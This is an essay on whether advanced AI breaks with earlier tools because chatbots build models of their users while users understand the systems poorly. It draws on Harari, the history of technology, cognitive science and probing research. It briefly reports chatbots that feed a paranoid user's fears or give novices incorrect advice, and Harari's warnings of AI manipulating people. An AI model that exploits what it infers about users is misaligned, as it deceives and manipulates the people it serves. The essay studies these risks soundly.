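# Tools that understand their users: whether advanced AI breaks with earlier technology

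## The argument and its premises

People have long thought of tools as extending their users' power. A hammer drives a nail that a fist cannot, and a telescope shows moons that the naked eye misses. In both cases, a person picks the goal and the device supplies the means. Francis Bacon wrote in the *Novum Organum* (1620) that human knowledge and human power come to the same thing, because someone who does not know the cause cannot produce the effect. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may not extend its users' power in the way that earlier tools did. AI systems hold information about their users, perhaps better information in some respects than the users have about themselves, while the users understand the systems poorly.

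A hammer holds no information about the carpenter and works the same for a nervous apprentice as for a calm master. A chatbot can answer the same question differently once it has guessed the user's age, mood or expertise. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI research organisation Transluce, gives a harmless example. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the chatbot gives the rate for the euro. If the user had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, the chatbot would have assumed Japan. The report also describes less benign cases, such as a chatbot that takes a user to be paranoid and then feeds their fears, or one that gives a novice programmer incorrect advice.

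This difference comes from a *user model*, which is information in a system about a particular user that changes what the system does for that user. The information need not come from the conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a separate program that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the age of the account and the hours when its owner is active. ChatGPT then restricts violent, sexual and some other content for accounts that seem to belong to minors. An adult misclassified as a minor can see the restriction in the settings and contest it. Users get no such notice when a chatbot guesses their traits while answering a question. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how language models infer demographic traits from users' questions, warns that other software may log these guesses and build profiles that users can neither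 inspect nor correct.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument is this:

1. Earlier tools extended human power because people understood them.
2. Earlier tools had no model of their users, and advanced AI systems do.
3. In some respects an AI system's model of a user is better than the user's model of himself or herself.
4. People do not understand these systems comparably well.
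5. In an interaction, the side with the better model of the other can steer the outcome.

Conclusion: Advanced AI does not by default extend its users' power as earlier tools did, and this is a decisive break.

If people drew power from their tools by understanding them (premise 1), and they do not understand AI systems comparably well (premise 4), then the old reason to expect a new technology to extend its users' power does not apply to AI. These two premises do not show that AI will fail to extend its users' power, because people might draw power from a poorly understood device in some other way. To rule this out, premise 1 would have to be that understanding is the only way, or at least the main way, that people draw power from tools.

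The rest of the argument concerns the system's knowledge of the user. Premise 2 is that the system has a model of its user, premise 3 is that the model is a good one, and premise 5 is that an advantage in knowledge becomes an advantage in power. Premise 2 also includes the claim that earlier tools had no such model. The words "decisive break" depend on that claim, because if some earlier tools already had models of their users, AI would be a larger case of something old.

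Premise 3 is probably the boldest of the five, and the argument can partly do without it. Premise 5 compares the system's model of the user with the user's model of *the system*, while premise 3 compares the system's model of the user with the user's knowledge of herself. A chatbot could be a much worse judge of its user than she is and still have the advantage under premise 5, because she may know next to nothing about the chatbot. A car dealer can likewise have the advantage over a customer who knows herself better than he does, if he knows more about her budget than she knows about his margin. But if premise 3 is true, the user loses a defence, because someone who knows her own weak points better than the system does has some chance of noticing when an answer exploits them.

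The conclusion also holds only "by default", so design, law or habit could give users back what they would otherwise lose. And it concerns only users. A system that steers its users might still be very effective at extending the power of its *deployer*, the company, state or person who runs an AI system that others use.

### Harari's two claims

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari has come close to this argument in speeches and interviews over several years. He makes two independent claims in them.

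One claim is that AI is an agent, not a tool. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, Harari contrasts AI with the printing press and the atom bomb. People invented both and decided what to print and which cities to bomb, but AI starts to make such decisions itself. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that the owner of an ordinary knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, while AI is a knife that can decide for itself (Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). These comparisons are about who decides how a technology is used, not who understands it, since a printer with no idea how his press worked would still have chosen the text.

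His other claim is that technology could know people's feelings better than they do. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, an interview on his earlier book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, he describes sensors that follow a person's heart, brain and blood pressure around the clock. A man asked why he is angry may deny being angry at all, while the sensors rate his anger at 6.8 out of ten. Such a system could predict his choices, manipulate his emotions and sell him a product or a politician. Harari agreed with the interviewer that this differs from the usual fear of robots seizing power. He expects people to hand over authority because the system's recommendations will, on average, be better than their own decisions. His example is a driver who has followed Google Maps for a couple of years and no longer knows her own city.

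Harari comes nearest to joining the pieces in an earlier Davos speech. *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020) offers a mock equation, B x C x D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to "hack humans". He says a system that understands people better than they understand themselves can predict their feelings and decisions, manipulate them, and in the end decide for them. This combines premises 3 and 5. Premise 4 comes a little later, when he says that a person who asks why the bank refused her a loan will hear only that the computer says no. His reason is that human brains lack the knowledge, computing power and data to follow its decisions.

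Harari does not state Premise 1, that people got power from older machines by understanding them. His comparison in 2020 is with the Gestapo and the KGB, which would have liked to know everyone this well but could not. One of his asides even fits poorly with the premise. He guesses that one percent of people, "to be very generous", understand the financial system. If he is right, nearly everyone already depends on a system they don't understand, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

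His version also differs from the five premises in other ways. His evidence for superior knowledge comes from biometric bracelets and brain signals, whereas a chatbot mostly has the text that people type. So a finding that chatbots guess their users' traits well would not confirm his forecast, and a failure of biometric mind-reading would not count for much against premise 3. He also puts the loss of understanding mostly in the future. In 2026 he still thought that humans think better than AI "at the present moment", but he said that in ten years perhaps nobody at Davos would understand finance. He compared people in that future to horses that see their owners trade them for gold coins and cannot grasp what money is. In the *Nexus* interview he goes further and makes unpredictability part of the definition of AI, so that a system is not AI if people can anticipate everything it will do. This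 settles too much by definition and doesn't help in finding out how well anyone understands a particular system.

Harari is also inconsistent about who ends up with the power. In the 2020 speech it is a company, a government or "a twenty-first-century Stalin". For that ruler the AI system is still an excellent tool, and it harms only the people he watches. In the later interview Harari warns dictators that an AI system would be a subordinate they cannot control, and that it could very easily manipulate a paranoid ruler. The 2020 danger depends only on the claim about knowledge, while the warning to dictators also depends on the claim about agency. Harari allows that things could go differently, and told Nautilus that there is no technical obstacle to having AI systems watch governments and companies on behalf of individuals.

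### Neither agency nor consciousness

Whether AI acts on its own is thus a separate question from whether it understands its users. A chatbot that only answers questions can have a detailed model of its user, while an old wall thermostat turns the heating on and off on its own but holds no information about the people in the house. Researchers were already arguing in 2012 over whether to build "tool AI" that would only give answers, and other writers still insist that AI is a tool like any other.

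Agency and knowledge can combine, and one of Harari's stories shows how hard they can be to separate. At Davos in 2026 he retold the half-legendary tale of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries won, then took the country for themselves. Harari tells it as a story about mercenaries who make their own decisions. But in his telling, they seize the country after noticing that the land is rich and its people are weak and disunited, which is knowledge about their employers.

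The argument doesn't address a third question, whether AIs are conscious. Harari said in 2026 that there is so far "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything, but he gave his warnings anyway. A user model requires stored information and a change in behaviour, and a plain database can provide both.

The two properties that do matter, whether people understand a thing and whether it models its user, can occur separately:

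| | No model of its user | A model of its user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People understand it well** | A hammer | A car that stores each driver's seat and mirror positions |
| **People understand it poorly** | scGPT, an AI model that biologists use to analyse gene activity in single cells | A chatbot that infers its user's age or expertise from the conversation |

The argument concerns the chatbot, which models its user and is also opaque. The car has a user model, strictly speaking, but the driver can see the stored seat position and change it with a lever, so nobody worries that it will influence them. With scGPT, the only difficulty is opacity. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, examined what the model represents internally and found that it captures biological variability only in part. A biologist who doesn't know this might trust scGPT too much, but the model has no information about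 the biologist that it could use to tailor its output.

### What is inside the chatbot

The chatbot runs on a *large language model*, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. In *training*, a computer gradually adjusts billions of numbers in the program until it predicts a huge body of human writing well, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Researchers writing on the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic compare the trained program to an author who must model the characters' psychology. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference he would rather not give, the program has to model what both of them believe and want. This is a *human model*, a system's model of how people in general think, choose, approve or err.

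Developers turn a language model into a chatbot with more training, in which people rate its answers and the answers they rate highly are reinforced. Choi and colleagues point out that this training also naturally leads to user models, since they help a chatbot tailor its answers to the reader and so earn higher ratings.

As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called *activations*. Researchers look for user models there, often with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to test whether some piece of information can be read from the activations. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report that several chatbots' activations contain readable estimates of the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status, and that these estimates appear to affect the answers. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't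 use. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender and phrasing, a probe could tell whether a message ended with a man's or a woman's name up to about 72 percent of the time, yet the name did not affect the answers, though the style of the wording did. Garg adds that a good probe score may reflect only what the user's own words already reveal. Changing the estimate and observing the model's behaviour gives better evidence. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal estimate of the user's intent without changing the request, and this changed whether the model refused.

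Such results matter for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, because a chatbot that estimates what its user knows could give a wrong answer exactly where she is unlikely to check it. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that tailoring is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. If premise 4 is true, though, this is hard to test by asking users, because few of them are fully informed.

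## Did people understand their earlier tools?

Premise 1 is that earlier tools extended human power because people understood them. Whether this is true depends a lot on what "understood" means, and people often use the word in several senses without distinguishing them. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" She wants to know which button to press, so an explanation of short-range radio waves would answer the question as worded but wouldn't help her.

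### Riding a bicycle and explaining one

*Operational understanding* is knowing how to use a tool to get a result. *Causal understanding* is knowing why it works, well enough to say what would happen if someone changed a part. *Predictive understanding* is knowing what it will do in given conditions, whether or not you know why.

A person can have any of these kinds of understanding without the others. Anyone who can ride a bicycle has operational understanding of it. A courier who has ridden through several winters also has predictive understanding, because she knows that her brakes take longer to stop her in the rain, but she may have no idea why. An engineer may know exactly why wet rims have this effect without ever having learned to ride.

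People who can ride a bicycle often have a poor understanding of how it works. A psychologist at the University of Liverpool gave 81 people an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing frame, pedals and chain. Forty-four percent made at least one mistake that would have kept the bicycle from working properly. They had the most trouble with the chain, which they tended to loop around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Choosing the right picture out of four was hardly easier. Another 94 people were strongly prompted beforehand to think about what the pedals and chain do, and 60 percent of them still made a drawing error. Even among the participants who seldom or never cycled, 97 percent had learned to ride. Only 9 percent of keen cyclists made a drawing error.

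If premise 1 is about operational understanding, it is true but does little to support the argument. People also have operational understanding of chatbots, since they can type a question and get an answer, so the contrast with premise 4 disappears. The argument works only if people understood earlier tools in a way they don't understand AI. Causal understanding would provide that contrast if people really had it for earlier tools.

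### Bacon's rule and Bacon's inventions

The causal reading goes back at least to Francis Bacon's aphorism on knowledge and power in *The New Organon*. Bacon added that a cause in theory serves as a rule in practice. If a candle-maker knows that heat melts wax, she has a rule that she can melt wax by heating it.

But people can know what works without knowing why, and Bacon knew this. A few aphorisms later he complained that the works known in his day came from chance and experiment more than from the sciences. Towards the end of the first book he wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the world, and that their origins were obscure. The Chinese had by then used gunpowder for centuries, but chemists did not work out oxygen's role in burning until the 1770s. So the aphorism makes more sense as a plan for the science Bacon wanted than as a description of how people had got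 their tools.

People did understand some later tools before building them. Chemists in Berlin found evidence of nuclear fission at the end of 1938, physicists explained it within weeks, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor four years later. It is hard to imagine anyone building a reactor by tinkering. The causal reading of premise 1 is about right for tools like this one.

### Engines, aspirin and cassava

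People used many other tools before they understood why they worked. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine near Dudley, in the English Midlands, to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. James Watt patented a design that used much less fuel in 1769. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked what was the most work an engine could get from a given amount of heat, but he still thought of heat as a kind of fluid. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850, nearly 140 years after Newcomen's engine, when steam was already driving mills, ships and railways.

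The steam engine is a weaker counterexample than it first looks, though, because its early builders had some causal understanding of it. Newcomen's contemporaries knew from air-pump experiments that air presses on things, and an engine builder could have said what would happen if the cold-water jet failed. But without a theory of heat, he could not say how far his engine was from the best possible one.

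Aspirin is a clearer case of a tool people used without understanding it. The German company Bayer began selling it in 1899, and in 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. For the 72 years in between, doctors knew the dose and the usual effect but had almost no idea how aspirin produced it. Prostaglandins also help protect the stomach lining, so before Vane's discovery nobody could properly explain why aspirin made some people's stomachs bleed.

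Bitter cassava is the hardest case for the premise. The root feeds many people in the tropics, but it contains compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon process it. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for about two days before baking them. The method is thousands of years older than the chemistry that explains it.

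Suppose one of these women tries to work out which steps she needs. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate sickness, so she would probably conclude that the rest is a waste of time. The remaining cyanide would harm her family slowly, over years, and she would have little chance of tracing the harm to the food. People were protected because they copied the technique faithfully, and they would have lost some of that protection if they had trusted their own causal reasoning. Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and some communities there still suffer from konzo, a paralysis of the legs linked to badly processed bitter roots.

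### A wheel that got faster

We cannot know exactly what a Tukanoan cook understood, but an experiment can bring us closer. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether people can improve a device over generations without understanding it any better. French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping one-metre track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. According to the French research agency CNRS, the wheel is faster when the weights are closer to the axle, and it accelerates better when its centre of mass starts higher up.

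The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student had five tries. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the last two arrangements the previous student had tried and how fast they were. Each student's reward depended partly on how well the next student did, so nobody had a reason to pass on a bad wheel. Afterwards the students took a test of causal understanding, in which they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would reach the bottom first.

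The first students' wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour on their last try, taking about 29 seconds to cover the track. By the fifth student, the average had risen to 145.7 metres per hour, and the maximum possible was about 154. The average score on the ten prediction questions did not improve, going from 4.60 to 4.47.

In another 14 chains, students could write down a theory for the next person. This did not make the wheels improve faster, and it had only a slight effect on understanding, which appeared among the last students in the chains. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, only six got a theory that mentioned both factors that matter, and 18 got one that mentioned neither. Students who inherited a theory about just one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other, apparently because they stopped trying the wheels that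 would have taught them about the other factor.

The students' wheels tended to have a centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, where it helps, so the students had some useful intuitions. Derex and colleagues could not tell whether these came from experience, schooling or some built-in sense of how objects move. The task was also simple, and every try gave a clear result within half a minute. A cassava cook has neither a simple task nor such quick, clear results. The experiment shows that people can improve a tool without a better theory of it, at least when the results come back quickly, but not that theories are useless in general.

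### Why tools seem better understood than they are

Premise 1 sounds plausible even though so much technology worked before anyone could explain it. Part of the reason may be that people overrate their own causal understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this error the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants in their study first learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Then they rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations for four of them. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

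The ratings fell once people had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004) later studied the illusion in children. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices again in three studies with 607 participants. They used more than people's own ratings. In the first study, for example, five trained judges also scored the written explanations. Making participants feel powerful increased their general overconfidence but had only a small effect on this illusion.

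The result about procedures matters for premise 1 because it suggests that people judge their operational understanding fairly well, and go wrong when they mistake it for causal understanding. Rozenblit and Keil also expected the error to be worse for devices with visible parts, because someone who can see a mechanism may feel that she understands it. If they are right, the difference people feel between understanding a bicycle and understanding a chatbot is partly misleading, because a cyclist can see the chain and feel that she knows what it does, while a chatbot user sees only a text box.

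### "Somebody understood it"

A defender of premise 1 can say that none of this matters, because users don't need to understand a tool if someone else does. The zip's designer understood it, and a driver who can't explain a gearbox can find a mechanic who can. Keil, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argue that every culture divides knowledge in this way, and that adults have a strong sense of who knows what and when to defer to an expert.

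With this reply, the premise holds for zips, gearboxes and microchips, but it implies something different about power. If a driver's power over her car depends on the mechanic's understanding, it also depends on the mechanic's honesty, and she was already relying on people who knew more than she did.

The reply fails for tools that nobody understood. In 1950, no pharmacologist could have explained how aspirin worked. Surgeons have used ether and later general anaesthetics since 1846, and scientists still do not fully agree on how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Experts did not fully understand even the bicycle. They usually explained that a riderless bicycle can keep itself upright because its spinning wheels act as gyroscopes and its front wheel trails behind the steering axis like a castor. In 2011, Dutch and American engineers built a small bicycle that had neither effect, and it still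 steadied itself.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists, too, sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, thinks that scientists may not differ much from laypeople here, and that science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, is less inclined to call this an illusion. He points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, since a complete one would require knowing every variable and condition involved. In his view, a scientist who treats her explanations as provisional is not fooling herself.

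If Heck is right about incompleteness, the defender has to choose a standard of understanding. No tool has ever met the standard of complete causal understanding. Newcomen's engine meets a standard of partial understanding, but AI systems might too, because engineers know a good deal about how they train them. To maintain the contrast between premises 1 and 4, the defender would have to compare how well people understand earlier tools and AI systems, drawing on research into the internals of present systems.

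The defender could more easily support a weaker claim, that causal understanding adds power even where it is not necessary. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel worked out his engine from Carnot's theory of heat, and it turned more of its fuel into work than steam engines did. Vane's discovery gave drug companies a definite target in their search for painkillers that would be easier on the stomach. These cases give people a good reason to want explanations, but they don't show that understanding is the only way, or even the main way, that people have drawn power from tools.

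### Opaque computers and learning machines

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. Opacity can therefore vary between people and over time, as with aspirin, which was opaque to everyone in 1950 and less so to pharmacologists after 1971. He calls a process *essentially* opaque to someone if she could never know all the relevant steps, given the kind of creature she is.

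Humphreys had computer simulations in mind. A program that forecasts the weather goes through more steps than a person could check in a lifetime, so forecasters compare the forecast with the weather that arrives. They have predictive understanding of the program's output, even though they cannot follow every step. Humphreys's 2004 book on computational science, *Extending Ourselves*, compares computers to instruments that extend the senses, and he did not conclude that such programs leave people less capable. His account comes close to denying premise 1, at least if "understood" means being able to follow the process.

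Two pioneers of computing had expected something like this opacity in machines that learn. Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with signals for reward and punishment, instead of programming an adult mind by hand. He thought its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent, especially if the machine came from a well-tried design. In ordinary computing, by contrast, a programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, which Turing said was itself a struggle to achieve. He was therefore willing to give up causal understanding but expected to keep some predictive understanding. He had tried to teach one such machine himself but didn't consider the attempt a real success.

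The mathematician Norbert Wiener was more worried, mainly about time. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine. But a machine can finish its task long before they understand it, as a car can hit a wall before the driver reacts. Newcomen's engine made only about a dozen strokes a minute, which gave its attendant time to notice a problem.

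Wiener's main example was an IBM checkers program that gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom to move. Between games, it reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit those that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such methods leave both designer and operator without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its decisions.

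Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Someone with a working off switch is in the same position if she cannot tell when to use it. He also imagined the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, who goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The owner could have understood every part of his factory and still failed to foresee that the bottles would not sell, so this example doesn't really depend on opacity.

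### What is left of premise 1

People often couldn't explain their earlier tools, but those tools behaved stably and did not adjust to the person using them. This weaker version of the premise still holds, and it also explains how people got power from tools they couldn't explain. They could learn by trial and error because a tool worked the same way from day to day, and they could copy someone else because it worked the same way for both of them. In the wheel experiment, the two arrangements each student inherited were useful only because the wheel rolled the same way for everyone.

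Learning machines put both conditions at risk. Wiener noted that a fixed checkers program will fall for the same trick every time, but one that learns from its games may stop. When a chatbot's answer depends on what it infers about the user, one person's experience is a less reliable guide for others.

Medicines mostly fit the weaker version. An aspirin tablet contains no information about the patient and does not adapt to her. But stability only helps in conditions that somebody has tested. A West German company sold thalidomide from 1957 as a safe sedative, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs before it withdrew the drug in late 1961. The drug had behaved the same way throughout, but nobody had properly checked its effects in pregnancy. In 1962 the United States began to require good evidence from controlled studies that a new drug works, but not an explanation of how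 it works, so the law in effect required predictive understanding. Antibiotics are a partial exception to stability, because bacteria evolve resistance and a dose that cured people in one decade may fail in another.

Markets are hard to fit into this contrast between AI and earlier tools. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek admired them for letting people act well on very little knowledge. Someone who uses tin needs to know only that its price has risen, not why. People can use a market, as they can aspirin, without understanding the causes behind it. But a market also responds to the people who use it. When a trader finds a pattern in share prices and buys shares based on it, the purchases move prices and the pattern shrinks. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns reported in academic papers and found in 2016 that returns from investing based on them were 58 percent lower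 after publication. A defender of the contrast could object that a market is a crowd of people, not a tool. That seems fair, but it excludes one of the main things people have used to get what they want.

Selectively bred animals pass one half of the test and fail the other. In the eighteenth century, Robert Bakewell mated his best sheep in Leicestershire with their own relatives to produce animals that fattened unusually fast. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored it until 1900. Breeders did not know why their method worked, but they could rely on it because a breed stays fairly constant from one generation to the next. A horse, however, learns who is riding it, and may ignore a timid novice and obey its owner. Horses are not a marginal exception, since they pulled the ploughs and carts of Europe well into the twentieth century. The defender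 can limit the weaker version to tools that do not learn, such as hammers, engines and pills, but horses already differed from those tools in the same way that chatbots do.

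## What it means for a tool to understand its user

Premise 2 is that earlier tools had no model of their users, and advanced AI systems do. Horses cast doubt on the first half, and some old computer programs cast more. The second half is harder to check than it looks, partly because people use "understands its user" for anything from scissors that suit a left hand to a salesman who can tell what will make a customer sign.

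### Four grades

A useful test throughout is to keep the request the same, change the user, and see whether the output changes. A calculator shows 12 for 3 × 4 no matter who presses the keys, so it fails. But a tool can pass for trivial reasons, so it helps to distinguish four grades of understanding and give each its own test.

With *fixed assumptions*, a designer guesses what users are like and builds the guess into the tool. A childproof cap assumes that an adult can push and twist at the same time and a toddler can't. The cap works the same way for everyone, so the test for a fixed assumption is whether a designer with a different picture of the users would have made a different cap. In *Users are individuals*, Rich (1983) called the software version a model of a canonical, or typical, user and argued that individuals often vary too much for it to be enough.

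A tool that uses *adaptive statistics* records what one person does and adjusts to it. A phone keyboard stops correcting "Siobhan" once its owner has typed the name often enough. The test for this is to swap two people's typing histories and see whether the corrections each person gets swap too.

A system that represents *beliefs and goals* tracks what the user thinks and wants, which can differ from what is true and from what she has done before. Suppose a woman wants to buy paint from a shop that closes at six. She believes it closes at eight and asks for a bus that gets there at seven. A timetable would only give her the bus. A system that represents her belief would also mention the closing time, but it wouldn't mention it to a man taking the same bus to meet a friend outside the shop. The test is whether changing only a belief or a goal changes the output sensibly, including for combinations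 that no programmer wrote in.

A system has *chosen effects* when it selects an output because of what it predicts the output will do to the user. The test is to change the effect the system is set to produce while keeping the user and the request the same. If engineers at a video site switch its target from clicks to hours watched, and the same viewer then gets different videos, the site was selecting videos for their predicted effect on the viewer.

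A tool can meet one grade without meeting those below it. The video site, for example, can choose videos for their effect using only statistics about past viewing, without any information about what the viewer believes. A user model has to concern a particular user, so not every grade counts as one. Fixed assumptions don't count, and chosen effects count only if the prediction is about that user in particular. An editor who picks the headline that most people will click needs only a human model.

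### A librarian, a paper clip and a film score

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that could suggest different novels to two people who both asked for a good one. Users typed a few words about themselves, some of which triggered *stereotypes*, or bundles of guesses about a type of person. The word "athletic", for example, triggered guesses about a taste for thrills. Several stereotypes could apply to the same person and conflict, so each guess had a numerical confidence rating. If a user turned a book down, Grundy asked what was wrong with it and revised its guesses.

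At Microsoft, Eric Horvitz and four colleagues went further with the Lumière project, which they described in 1998. Their program estimated what an Excel user wanted to do and whether she needed help. It could observe neither directly, so it inferred them from signs such as pauses, or menus that she opened and closed without choosing anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 users need help with charts, and that 60 percent of them open and close menus this way, compared with 10 percent of the other 90. Of the 15 users who do this, 6 need help, so the probability that any one of them needs it is 40 percent. The program combined many such signs and weighed the benefit of helping against the annoyance of an interruption.

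Lumière represented a user's goals, but only those the researchers had listed in advance. The animated paper clip in Microsoft Office 97 came out of this research, but it had no lasting profile of the user's skills and relied on only a few recent actions. That may be part of why it kept offering letter-writing help to people who had written letters for years.

Recommenders that use *learned vectors* can use categories that their makers hadn't thought of, which Grundy and Lumière could not. A vector is a list of numbers. The program gives each viewer and each film a random vector, then adjusts the vectors until they roughly reproduce the ratings that viewers have already given. To predict a new rating, it multiplies the matching numbers in the viewer's and film's vectors, adds up the results, and adds the average rating.

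Say the average is 3.6 stars, Ana's vector is (1.2, −0.5) and a film's vector is (0.8, 0.4). Her predicted rating is

3.6 + (1.2 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 3.6 + 0.96 − 0.20 = 4.36 stars.

Ben's vector is (−0.5, 1.0), so his predicted rating is 3.6 − 0.40 + 0.40 = 3.6 stars. The site recommends the film to Ana and perhaps not to Ben. If Ana then gives it only 2 stars, the prediction was 2.36 too high, and the program moves her vector a little away from the film's. With a step of one tenth of the error, her vector becomes about (1.01, −0.59), and her predicted rating for the same film drops to 4.17.

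Nobody decides what the two numbers mean. The first might end up high for people who like car chases, but an engineer would have to guess this from the films that score high on it. Real systems use far more than two numbers. They contain no statement about what Ana believes, but they easily pass the common test. They were well established by 2009, when a team won a million dollars from Netflix partly by using them.

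So the first half of premise 2 is true of hammers, steam engines and aspirin, but false of much software from 1979 onwards. A defender could say that the early user models were harmless because their makers could read them. That is fair for Grundy, since Rich could look up every guess it had made about a reader, but not for learned vectors.

### What two theorems prove

Two theorems look as if they might support the second half of the premise by proving that any capable system must model whatever it deals with, including its users.

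*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is about regulators, which keep an outcome steady while a system around them varies. An example is a driver who holds her car in its lane in a gusty wind. In the paper's theorem, a regulator is more successful when the outcome has lower *entropy*, meaning that it is more predictable. Suppose the driver sometimes steers hard and sometimes gently in response to the same gust. If the two responses put the car in different places, she could make its position more predictable by always using the better one. If they put it in the same place, the second response is an unnecessary complication. A regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible therefore has exactly one response to each state of the system.

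In the theorem, "model" means only this rule from states to responses. A rule that gave the same response to every state would count as a model if that response were always the best one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that the regulator must behave deterministically, and that calling this behaviour a model is an interpretation.

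They prove something stronger. Their agent is a program that receives goals and acts in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability *P*. A goal can be a chain of sub-goals, and *n* is the length of the longest chain the agent can handle. The agent need not be perfect, but for every such goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. Then anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can work out each probability with an error of at most

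$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals. For example, a lever might open a door with some unknown probability, and the agent can aim for the door to open either at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so if the experimenter varies this threshold, the agent's choice will switch near the true frequency. An agent that chooses well on all such questions must encode the probability in its behaviour, whether or not its builders intended this.

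If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is zero, the error is at most 0.1 for *n* = 51 and at most 0.05 for *n* = 201. For a rare transition with *P* = 0.01, the bound at *n* = 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent might have learned nothing about it. Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

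This is a real result about agents and their environments, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has a detailed model of each user. The proof assumes that the agent can see its environment's whole state, while a user's beliefs and moods are mostly hidden from a chatbot. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), concerns environments that the agent sees only in part. Even there, the result would imply a model of a particular user only if the chatbot succeeded at long chains of goals that depend on how that person differs from other people. If it can do well by treating everyone as a typical user, the result shows at most that it has a model of people in general. The things that set one person apart are also often rare, and the bound lets an agent ignore rare things.

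Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals for its very next step without having learned any world model. A chatbot trained only to earn a good rating for its next reply is arguably close to this case. They note that their theorem shows that the information exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Conant and Ashby's theorem supports premise 2 even less, since a chatbot may not be trying to keep its users steady. Part of the trouble is the word "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" is still ambiguous, and that people can view any policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing one.

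### Reading a user off the activations

The alternative to a proof is to look inside a chatbot, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did with Meta's open-source LLaMa2Chat-13B in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They could not find real conversations labeled with the users' traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama chatbot play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, which produced 13,900 conversations. They added words such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained linear probes on the activations at that point. On conversations held back for testing, the probes picked the right category at least 94 percent of the time.

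Garg tested a much cruder classifier that used only the frequency of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations, without a language model.

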